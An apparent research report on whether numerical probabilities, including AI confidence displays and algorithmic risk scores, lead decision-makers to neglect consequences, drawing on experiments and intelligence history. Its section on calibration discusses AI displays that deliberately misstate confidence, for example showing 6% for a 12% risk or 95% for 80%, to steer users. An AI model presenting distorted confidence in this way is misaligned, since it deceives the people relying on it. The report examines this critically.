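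People do not all respond as these averages suggest. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes earlier research in which 25–49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. One study in the review by Ancker and colleagues found that people trusted percentages most when they had no more than one decimal place.

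A range leaves the reader to decide which values within it are most likely. Suppose a doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 10%, and the screen shows a risk of 6% to 18%. A doctor who thinks values near the middle are most likely would act on about 12% and treat, while one who thinks the low end is more likely might act on 8% and not treat. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range*, found that people differ substantially in how likely they think the different values within a range are, whether the range describes a probability or an outcome.

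*Seeing what you want to see* reports that people's motives and worldviews influence these pictures, even after accounting for their numeracy and reasoning ability. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A doctor afraid of causing a bleed could therefore read the range as a reason not to treat. The doctor would then be letting the consequences change the probability instead of weighing them openly. Showing the most likely value with the range would leave less room for this.

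Designers could also replace the range with a label. In two experiments, *Making sense of uncertainty* (Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues, 2012) compared numerical ranges with labels that described uncertainty as high or low. The labels drew people's attention to uncertainty they might otherwise have overlooked, but ranges helped them more with questions about specific outcomes. Some people also appeared to give the labels too much weight and made choices that conflicted with their own values. This is closer to attribute substitution than the results on trust are, because an easily read label took the place of something people cared about. But the labels described uncertainty, so the experiments don't show that a probability would have the same effect.

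### Weather forecasts with known costs

The strongest evidence for giving people probabilities comes from research on weather forecasts. In three experiments published in 2012, the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide each time whether to pay for salt or risk a larger penalty if the road froze. Some participants saw only a forecast of the overnight low temperature, while others also saw how uncertain the forecast was.

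People with the uncertainty information made better decisions overall. They salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not, and they trusted the forecast more. They did best when they also received advice on what to do.

Good decisions in this task require attention to costs. If salt costs a sixth of the penalty, the manager should salt the road whenever the chance of ice is above about 17%. At 25%, that means salting even though the road will probably stay clear. Someone who considered only whether ice was likely would leave it unsalted. The improvement would therefore be hard to explain if probabilities generally made people ignore consequences.

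The experiments don't rule out a smaller loss of attention to consequences. The people with ordinary forecasts had less information, so a large gain from knowing the chance of ice could hide a slight reduction in the weight people gave to the penalty. The players in Erev and Wallsten's video-game study also had definite payoffs, but explicit probabilities made them less sensitive to those payoffs. One possible reason is that a road manager with fixed costs can settle on one threshold and use it every night, while someone choosing among different gambles has to consider the payoffs each time.

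The weather experiments are good evidence that people can use a probability well when someone has already measured the consequences, but people seldom have such measurements in medicine or war.

### Language models that state their confidence

Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging how accurate the answers were and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

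A year earlier, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

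Both studies support wording that matches a model's real confidence, but neither varied the stakes, so they show only that people can learn when to rely on an answer. The research on side effects suggests that a percentage would be harder to misread than a phrase. It would still need a clear label, because a model's confidence in its answer differs from the probability of an event. For example, a model could be 90% sure that a patient's risk of a clot is below 15%. A doctor who saw only "90%" beside "clot" could mistake a fairly low risk for a very high one.

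## Experiments in which people decide with an algorithm's probability in front of them

Most experiments with algorithmic scores record people's decisions but not how much risk they perceived, so they can't show whether a score changed people's beliefs about risk or how they acted on those beliefs. Green and Chen (2021) ran the most direct test of this so far, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

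Two earlier studies of simulated sentencing show why such a test was necessary. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2014) reports a randomised experiment in which 83 law students sentenced fictional defendants. Seeing a risk score led them to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. Starr took this as evidence that scores increase the weight people give to the risk of reoffending, but the scores may also have changed the students' estimates of that risk. A student who thought both defendants had a 40% chance of reoffending, and then saw 70% for one and 20% for the other, would lengthen the first defendant's sentence and shorten the second's without giving risk any more weight.

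In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges to sentence a fictional defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively affluent. Half the conditions included a risk assessment. With the assessment, judges were more likely to incarcerate the poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate the affluent one. The sentences alone don't show whether judges gave risk more weight or whether the assessment raised their estimate of the poor defendant's risk and lowered their estimate of the affluent defendant's.

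### How Green and Chen separated beliefs from decisions

Green and Chen analysed responses from 2,140 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About half played a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial or keep them in jail. The rest played a government official deciding whether to approve a loan for home improvements. The instructions explained that risk was only one consideration. Defendants who are detained can lose their jobs, for instance, and government loans exist partly to help people whom banks turn away.

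The cases came from real records of 300 defendants and 300 borrowers, so the researchers knew who had missed a court date, been rearrested or failed to repay. Half the participants also saw a score from a statistical model, rounded to the nearest 10%, with no recommendation.

Green and Chen had different people make the decisions and estimate the risk, so that being asked about probability would not influence the decisions. Three-quarters of the participants made decisions about 30 cases each, and the other quarter estimated the risk in 40 cases each. For every defendant and borrower, they separately averaged about 18 estimates from people who had seen the score and about 18 from people who had not. They used each average as the perceived risk for participants who made decisions under the same condition, with or without the score.

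### What changed

The score made risk estimates more accurate in both settings, but decisions did not follow the estimates closely.

| Average | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Bail: perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Bail: defendants detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Loans: perceived risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loans: applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The loan result is more surprising. Only 15.3% of these borrowers had defaulted, so people without the score greatly overestimated the risk of default, and the score corrected much of their error. If people had acted on their beliefs as before, they would have approved many more loans. Instead, the rejection rate rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

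Green and Chen then estimated the decision function in each setting. For bail, with r as perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, the fitted curves are

score hidden: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60r

score shown: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87r

Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 when people didn't see the score and by 2.39 when they did. For loans, the score hardly changed the effect of each extra 10 points, but people who saw it were more likely to reject applicants at every level of perceived risk.

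| Perceived risk | Detained, score hidden | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, score hidden | Loan rejected, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 40% | 42% | 40% | 15% | 31% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% | 36% | 62% |

The loan figures in the bottom row are extrapolations, because participants who saw the score almost never gave a borrower an average risk above 46%.

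At face value, the bail curves resemble substitution, because likelihood had more influence on who went to jail. The loan curves resemble it less. Participants who saw the score were no more responsive to differences in likelihood, but they were more cautious at every level of likelihood, as if they gave more weight to the harm of a default or less to the benefit of helping a homeowner. Green and Chen say they don't know why the two settings differed.

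Participants didn't appear to notice any change. Afterwards, they divided 100 points among four considerations according to how much a judge or loan official should value each. People who had seen the score gave 39 points to a borrower's likelihood of repaying and people who hadn't seen it gave 41, but the difference was not significant. On another question, those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. These questions were about how officials ought to decide, so they only indirectly measure whether participants knew how they themselves had decided.

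### Disagreement as an explanation for the bail result

The inference depends on treating the average of other people's estimates as each decision-maker's own belief. The average doesn't show how much people disagree, and they probably disagree less when they all see the same score. That could make the bail curve steeper even if nobody changed how they acted on their beliefs.

Suppose everyone detains a defendant when they think his risk is above 45%, whether or not they see an algorithm's score. If their estimates for one defendant average 60%, some people will still put his risk below 45% and release him. If seeing the score brings their estimates closer to that average, fewer people will be below 45%, and more will detain him. If the estimates average 30% instead, the same change will leave fewer people above 45%, so fewer will detain him.

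The next table shows this calculation for two invented amounts of disagreement. In both cases, the estimates form a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 percentage points without the score and 18 with it.

| Average estimate | Detained in the example, score hidden | Detained in the example, score shown | Green and Chen's curve, score hidden | Green and Chen's curve, score shown |
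|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 20% | 28% | 22% |
| 60% | 72% | 80% | 70% | 79% |

The example comes close to the actual curves even though every person in it uses the same threshold throughout. The actual curves also cross 50% at nearly the same perceived risk, about 46% without the score and 45% with it, as one would expect if the typical threshold had not changed.

The invented spreads average 22 points, about the same as the average spread that Green and Chen report for their participants' estimates. But they don't report the spread separately for people who did and did not see the score, so readers can't tell whether disagreement fell by the roughly 30% needed, in this simple model, to explain the whole change. Their statistical model allows for participants who are stricter than others in every case, which would remove some of the problem, but not for participants who disagree about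 which defendants are dangerous.

An earlier experiment makes a substantial fall plausible. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people to estimate risk for defendants from the same court records. Those who saw a score matched it exactly in 40.8% of their estimates. On average, their estimates were 61% of the way from the guesses of people who saw no score to the score.

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Green and Chen consider four other explanations, but not this one. The closest is that seeing a score makes people more confident in their own estimates, which would also steepen the curve. They reject it partly because participants who saw the score did not report more confidence. They also point out that confidence can't explain the loan result, and argue that the bail result probably has the same cause. Neither argument rules out disagreement in the bail setting,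 because people can converge on a number without feeling surer of it, and the two results may have different causes.

### Whether loan officials believed the score

Less disagreement about risk can't explain the loan result. Most perceived risks were well below the level at which people usually rejected an application, so less disagreement should have reduced rejections further. A better explanation is that the score had less effect on people making decisions than on people making estimates.

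There are reasons to expect the score to influence risk estimates more than decisions. People who estimated risk could earn up to $1 extra for accuracy, and they answered in the same 10% steps as the score, so it was easy to copy. People who made decisions had no bonus and answered yes or no. Under the compatibility principle from research on gambles, a percentage should have more influence on an answer that is also a percentage. If decision-makers still believed that a typical borrower had a risk near 38%, they would have rejected about as many applications as before. Green and Chen's method would then put their perceived risk at 24%, making them look unusually cautious.

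Green and Chen consider this possibility and reject it. The score lowered perceived risk for 92.3% of borrowers, but only 52.0% of those borrowers had a lower rejection rate when decision-makers could see the score. They argue that to explain this, the score would have had to lower estimates in one group and raise them in the other, which they consider implausible. However, if decision-makers had ignored the score, about half the rejection rates would have risen and half fallen by chance. Each rate is based on about 40 decisions, so chance differences of several percentage points are normal.

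Decision-makers took some account of the score. Rejections tended to fall more, or rise less, for borrowers whose perceived risk fell most. The score also slightly increased the share of good borrowers whom participants rejected, from 17.3% to 18.5%, and people who ignored it would have had no reason to reject more. The two explanations may both be partly right, with decision-makers believing the score less than the estimators did and also becoming somewhat more cautious.

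Both alternatives also affect how to interpret the evidence on awareness. If participants acted on their beliefs in the same way as before, they had no change to notice. In the 2019 experiment, people could generally tell how strongly a score had influenced their estimates.

### Whether the decisions got worse

Green and Chen present the changes as harmful, and their case is fairly simple for loans. In a simulation with about 4,200 other borrowers, rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if the score had changed only beliefs, but would have risen to 23.2% with the new decision function as well. These results depend on the simulation's assumption that decision-makers held the same beliefs as estimators.

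The bail results are mixed. Participants who saw the score detained fewer defendants, and "accuracy" rose from 56.7% to 58.4%. The word is in quotation marks in the paper because releasing a fairly risky defendant can be right if detention would do more harm. The share of defendants who were detained but would have caused no trouble also fell. But the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points.

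In another simulation, which isolates the effect of the new decision function for bail, the function lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, widening the gap by 1.9 points. The abstract mentions only the wider gap. Readers could call this result a harm or an improvement for both groups, depending on whether they care more about equal treatment or about how many people are in jail.

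*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that unless participants face a well-defined decision problem, researchers have no formal basis for saying that people behaved worse with one display than with another. Its example is an experiment on election forecasts, but the objection also applies here. Nobody told Green and Chen's participants how many needless detentions were worth accepting to prevent one missed court date, so there was no correct detention rate.

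The participants were not judges or loan officers. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) warns that people on crowdsourcing websites are not representative of experts. Green and Chen argue that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases in experiments. A similar effect among professionals is therefore plausible, but a judge who decides bail every day has settled habits that a newcomer lacks. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a field experiment with a real judge, found little overall effect of the risk score in preliminary data.

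The substitution claim is about calibrated probabilities, but the 2021 paper reports only how well its scores discriminate (0.67 for bail and 0.69 for loans, where 0.5 is guessing). Its bail score was probably close to calibrated. Green and Chen's 2019 bail model used the same records, the same type of algorithm and the same five facts about each defendant, and they found it well calibrated at every score it gave, from 10% to 60%. There is no such evidence for the loan score.

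The experiment also omits the most specific test of the substitution claim. Every participant within a setting had the same description of the stakes, so the results can't show whether a steeper response to risk comes with a weaker response to the stakes or with an unchanged one.

### Experiments that vary the stakes

No experiment has come to light that both shows or hides an AI's probability and varies the stakes, although one may exist.

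The experiment closest to this report's question is in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022). Its 493 participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested within three years. For each case, they first gave a probability and a yes-or-no answer, then saw a well-calibrated model's probability and could revise both. They knew that the model was calibrated and had read an explanation of what that meant. In the last 15 cases, participants earned money for correct yes-or-no answers, at rates that differed between groups.

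| Group | Correct "rearrest" | Correct "no rearrest" | Best to answer "rearrest" when the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching rearrests pays more | 36 cents | 18 cents | 33% |
| Equal pay | 27 cents | 27 cents | 50% |
| Clearing defendants pays more | 18 cents | 36 cents | 67% |

The last column follows from the threshold formula. For a defendant with a 50% chance of rearrest, people in the top group should have answered "rearrest" and people in the bottom group "no rearrest". Fogliato and colleagues expected answers to lean toward the better-paid outcome but found no evidence that the payments had any effect.

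People had a calibrated probability and seemed to ignore the payoffs, but this gives only limited support to the substitution claim because there was no group that never saw a probability. If the payments had no effect even on people's first answers, the model's probability could not have weakened their response to stakes, since they had none. Participants also had to state their own probability before every choice, which could have made them focus on likelihood from the start.

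The test was weak in other ways. In seven of the 15 paid cases, two models both put the chance of rearrest above 70% or below 30%, so the best answer was the same at all three rates of pay. In the other eight, choosing well was worth only a few cents. The screen also showed the model's own yes-or-no prediction, which used a threshold of 50% whatever the rate of pay. Anyone who followed that prediction would have disregarded the rate of pay, perhaps without considering the probability.

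Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, had also varied the payoffs. In their third study, they gave some participants a financial incentive to avoid wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend, and others an incentive to avoid wrongly predicting that a defendant would not. Neither incentive made participants more sensitive to a computer's advice; only paying them to follow it did. However, the advice was only that a defendant "will" or "will not" commit a crime, so participants never saw a probability for the case. The researchers also tested whether stakes change how people use advice, while the substitution claim is about whether a probability changes how people respond to stakes.

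### Whether calibration changes what people do

If people rely heavily on a probability, making it more accurate should change their actions. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) by showing different people different versions of the same model's predictions. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. After each case, they learned what had happened.

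The uncalibrated forecasts gave probabilities of rain that differed from the actual frequency by about 9 percentage points on average. Calibration reduced this gap to less than 1 point, but it made almost no difference to how much people trusted the model or how closely their actions followed its predictions. Participants may not have noticed, since 20 cases are too few to reveal an error of 9 points.

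A further adjustment did have an effect. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Its usual formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it receives, and γ sets the strength of the distortion. Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71, an estimate from an international survey. At that value, people treat 90% as about 79% and 12% as about 19%. The researchers ran the formula backwards to find a number that people would treat as the true probability. People's actions then followed the predictions more closely than with the calibrated model, in both experiments. Trust did not change.

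For a patient with a 12% risk of a clot, the adjusted display would show about 6%. That may help someone who distorts probabilities as the formula assumes, but a doctor who compares the number with a 10% threshold would withhold a drug that the patient should have. The adjustment also assumes that w(p) is the probability people believe, although Weber's review found that people can believe a probability accurately and still choose as if it were different. In that case, the display would correct the decision by giving the person a false belief.

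A more basic problem with using these results to judge decisions is that Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between each person's actions and the model's predictions. Someone who decided by likelihood alone would have a very high correlation, higher than someone who also considered what was at stake in each case. A display that led people to decide by likelihood alone could therefore look like a success. This matters less for the rain forecasts, where participants had the same sort of activity in mind throughout. The groups were also small, with 30 or 35 people for each version, and nobody had to cancel a real event.

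Nizri and colleagues report that Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. Exaggeration can help if people otherwise give good advice too little weight. It is riskier when one possible mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose an AI reports a 95% probability for a diagnosis when its actual estimate is 80%. A surgeon who should operate only if the diagnosis is at least 90% certain would go ahead, even though the exaggeration might make surgeons' diagnoses more accurate on average.

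### Matching the AI's confidence to the user's

A calibrated probability can also be hard to combine with what a person already knows. Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez showed in 2023 that even a rational expert may be unable to make the best decisions by trusting an AI more when its confidence is higher. Suppose, for example, that a doctor is worried about half the patients at each of two predicted risks, for reasons the system can't see.

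| Actual share with clots | System says 10% | System says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is not worried | 2% | 28% |
| Doctor is worried | 18% | 12% |
| All patients | 10% | 20% |

The system is calibrated, since 10% of patients with a prediction of 10% have clots, as do 20% of those with a prediction of 20%. But with a decision threshold of 15%, doctors should treat the patients who worry them if the prediction is 10% and not if it is 20%, which no sensible doctor would guess. The figures are contrived, but they show why calibration across all patients doesn't guarantee that a higher prediction is a better reason to treat the patients a doctor is worried about.

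The two researchers call a system aligned with its user if the actual chance of the event never falls when the AI's probability rises, the person's own confidence rises, or both do. They have also found in experiments that closer alignment is correlated with better human decisions.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that under perfect alignment, the best policy is to act whenever the AI's probability is above a threshold that depends on the person's own confidence. For example, a doctor would use a lower threshold for a patient who worries them than for one who does not.

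Alignment also makes the policy easier to learn from experience. A doctor who distinguishes five levels of worry, and whose system can give any whole percentage from 0 to 100, faces 505 combinations. Without alignment, the doctor may have to learn separately what to do in each one. With it, there are only five thresholds to learn. In the worst case without alignment, the total loss compared with the best policy grows at least in proportion to

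√(levels of human confidence × possible AI probabilities × number of decisions)

With perfect alignment, the bound no longer depends on the number of possible AI probabilities, though it includes a small extra factor that depends on the number of decisions. In data from two experiments with people, assuming alignment was still useful when alignment was only approximate.

These results assume that the person learns the outcome of every case and that each outcome has the same value in every case. A patient with a history of ulcers would need different thresholds. The doctor would then learn more slowly from experience, having seen fewer patients of each kind, and a rule learned from ordinary patients would be wrong for this patient.

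### Teaching people to judge probabilities

The experiments described so far examine how people decide while they can see the AI's probability. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested what people learn from seeing it. Three hundred novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with correct answers, then with an AI's predictions, and finally judged new images without help.

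The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group of participants saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given that accuracy. A second group saw calibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted category.

Only people who had seen the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration score (lower is better) improved from 0.063 to 0.041, which means the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20. According to the study's fitted curve, and ignoring a small overall bias, the true frequency when they said 90% was about 65% at the start and about 77% by the end. They had mainly learned to give fewer extreme answers. Their ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart did not improve significantly more than the other groups' did.

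The study measured probability estimates, not decisions, so it doesn't directly test whether people neglect consequences. It does show that a display can still affect a person's estimates after it is gone. In an experiment on substitution where doctors see many cases, researchers would have to measure perceived risk throughout, because a measurement from the start might no longer apply by the end.

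The study also shows a conflict for hospitals that want an AI to train doctors as well as advise them. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient today needs the calibrated probability, because the decision threshold applies to the actual risk. An overconfident trainee may learn more from an AI that understates its confidence, but acting on its output could lead to the wrong treatment.

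## Intelligence estimates: the record and the experiments with officials

Intelligence analysts have argued since the 1950s about how precisely to state a probability to someone who will act on it, and designers of AI advisors now face the same problem. American analysts have mostly used estimative language, a set of standard words such as "likely". The officials who read their estimates decide whether to launch raids and invasions, so they resemble the decision-makers in the substitution claim more than students choosing between lotteries do.

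### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies jointly reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies was "a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that oversaw the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

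Suppose it was worth sending Yugoslavia weapons only if the chance of an attack was above 40%. A reader who took the phrase to mean 20% would send none, and one who took it to mean 65% would send them, even if they agreed on how bad an invasion would be.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave five phrases numerical meanings, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought a writer could convey only a general impression of uncertain matters. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chose the words. Kent admitted this and deplored it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which Wark published alongside Kent's article, reports a survey of 240 analysts and 63 policy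 officers, who generally agreed on the meaning of "likely" and "probable" but not of "possible".

Kent also noticed that a standard word can make a serious outcome sound negligible. If something important has a 30% chance of being true, he writes, calling it "improbable" will probably sound much more negative than the writer intends. Likewise, a doctor might dismiss a clot described as "very unlikely" even when the risk is 12% and the threshold for treatment is 10%. A percentage would make it easier for the doctor to take the consequences into account.

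### Directive 203

The current American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, issued the directive.

| Standard term | Alternative term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
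| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Several of these ranges are wide enough to contain a decision threshold. An attack with a 6% chance and one with an 18% chance are both called "very unlikely", but a minister who should prepare for anything above 10% needs to tell them apart.

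The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which is how strong the analyst thinks the evidence and reasoning are. It bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. The distinction is hard to keep in practice. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) write in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence."

Under other parts of the directive, analysts should address the implications of their findings and take particular care to consider alternatives when an unlikely event could have a large impact. This goes beyond stating a probability, but it doesn't require analysts to estimate how much each outcome matters.

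Intelligence estimates have sometimes used one phrase to convey both likelihood and consequences. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reproduces a page that accompanied American estimates in the 2000s and explained their vocabulary. According to this page, "we cannot rule out" refers to an unlikely event "whose consequences are such that it warrants mentioning". Replacing the phrase with "4%" would tell the reader how unlikely the event was, but not that it mattered. The phrase signals that the event matters, but it could mean 4% or 15%. Kent similarly objected to writing that a country is willing "to risk" something, because the word merges that country's estimate of the odds with how unacceptable the outcome would be.

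### The official case against numbers

According to a 2007 intelligence estimate on Iraq, numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes this and a 2015 memorandum in which the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

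The same agency had once tried using numerical probabilities. In the early 1970s, senior officials at the Pentagon and the White House complained that intelligence reports hid how uncertain their conclusions were. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director in 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, analysts could do better too. From January 1976, the agency added percentages to selected reports, along with a letter grade from A to C for confidence in the sources.

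The agency then asked 750 readers for their opinion, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and few liked the letters, so in July the agency dropped the letters and began giving percentages for all major judgments in one of its main series of reports. The practice lasted at least until August 1977, and probably about two years longer. Marchio thinks it ended largely because the officials who had pushed for it left. Other readers had never much wanted numbers. One analyst recalled that the agency gave too little training and did not consistently check whether its judgments were accurate. Without those checks, the agency could not know whether its percentages were calibrated.

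Some analysts in the trial worried that a percentage might make a hunch look more precise than it was, and the readers' replies are some of the earliest evidence on this objection. Most of the readers who favoured percentages believed that the figures increased their confidence in the agency's judgments. The survey can't settle whether this was a benefit or the problem the analysts feared. Only 17% of the readers replied, and they described what they thought of the numbers, not what they had decided with them.

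When people avoid numbers, they don't necessarily discuss the consequences instead. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more American soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman and colleagues point out that the action with the best chance of success may still not be worth taking. McChrystal's report didn't explicitly address whether the extra soldiers would improve that chance enough to justify the expected costs.

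### The Bay of Pigs

In early 1961, President John F. Kennedy was considering a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), they had privately agreed that its chance of success was about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the Joint Chiefs' report, later claimed that they had expected people to understand "a fair chance" as "not too good".

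Readers may well have taken "a fair chance" as encouragement. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people at a workshop what probability the phrase meant, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. In *War and Chance*, Friedman writes that senior officials repeatedly cited the Joint Chiefs' judgment over the following weeks as they debated whether to go ahead.

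The threshold formula shows roughly how much the misunderstanding could have mattered. If the chance of success is 30%, invading is better than cancelling only if the gain from success would be at least 2.3 times the loss from failure, both measured against cancelling. At 60%, the gain need be only about two-thirds of the loss. A president could reasonably invade at 60% and cancel at 30%.

The summary left unclear both how likely success was and what it depended on. Elsewhere in their assessment, the Joint Chiefs said that ultimate success would depend on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Without either, they expected the Cuban army eventually to destroy the beachhead. They also judged that the supply arrangements would fail against moderate, determined resistance. The sentence with "a fair chance" mentions none of these risks and ends by suggesting that even a plan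 that fell short of full success could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow.

A new landing site then changed the consequences of failure. The Joint Chiefs had assessed a landing near a small city, where exiles driven off the beach could withdraw into nearby hills and join local guerrillas. Kennedy wanted a more remote site, and the CIA chose the Bay of Pigs, which had swamps on both sides. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion* notes that the exiles could not easily disperse there if they met opposition. About 1,500 landed in April. Within three days, 140 were dead and nearly 1,200 were prisoners.

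The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Kennedy never asked how the operation might go wrong, how likely failure was or how to reduce the risks. He did think about the political consequences of cancelling it, since the exiles might tell the press that he had abandoned them and his opponents would call him soft on communism. He seems to have given considerable weight to those consequences and too little to the consequences of failure. The case shows that people can neglect the consequences of failure without a precise number to distract them, but it is not an example of substitution as the claim defines it, because nobody gave Kennedy a crisp probability.

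We can't know whether the figure "30%" would have changed Kennedy's decision. He approved the plan even though several advisers opposed it outright. The defeat also doesn't prove that the Joint Chiefs were right about the odds, since a plan with a 60% chance of success fails four times in ten.

### The bin Laden raid

In spring 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living. *The Point Of Probabilities* reports that the leader of the CIA team was 95% certain bin Laden was there and that most others put the chance at about 80%. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that the lowest estimates were 30% or 40%, and that Obama found the discussion confusing and even misleading. He decided to treat the odds as even.

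In an interview published by the radio station WUSF (2014), Friedman objected that this implicitly gave the most weight to the lowest estimates, which he considered the least credible. He would have preferred a weighted average, with a separate statement of how confident the analysts were. For instance, if three advisers had said 80%, one 95% and one 40%, an equally weighted average would be 75%.

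Obama approved the raid at what he considered even odds. He therefore acted as if the benefit of finding bin Laden was at least as great as the harm of raiding the wrong house, leaving aside the chance that the raid would fail even if bin Laden was there. Anyone who weighed the outcomes that way would also have approved the raid at 75%, so handling the estimate loosely probably did no harm.

*The Point Of Probabilities* says Obama was well aware that an attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran had ended in fiasco, and that this may be why President Jimmy Carter didn't win a second term. This is some evidence against the substitution claim, since Obama was given percentages and evidently still thought about what failure would mean. But a single account of a successful decision can't show whether he would have given failure more weight without the percentages.

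A single case can't show which advisers were well calibrated, so bin Laden's presence in the compound doesn't show that 95% was the best estimate.

### How officials respond to numbers

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran two experiments comparing decisions made with and without numerical probabilities, a comparison that isn't possible from the historical record. The experiments had 407 national security officials and 3,017 online respondents in total. The officials were students in two advanced military education programmes. Most were American officers at about the rank of colonel or just below, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

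The first experiment tested the official argument against using numbers, which is that percentages create an illusion of rigour. If they do, they might make leaders more willing to act, exaggerate their reactions to good and bad odds, or make them less willing to wait for more information. Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or military aid to another country's forces, with the probabilities in either words or percentages. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and for waiting for more information.

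One group of 199 officials read only the hostage case, in a version with middling odds. Percentages reduced their average support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their average support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials and 1,458 of the online respondents read all three cases, each in an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic version. The table shows how much percentages changed support for acting.

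| Case | 199 officials | 208 officials | Online respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.81 | −0.92 | −0.98 |
| Hostage rescue, all versions | Not tested | −0.32 | −0.74 |
| Drone strike, all versions | Not tested | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Military aid, all versions | Not tested | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| All cases | Not tested | −0.10 | −0.45 |

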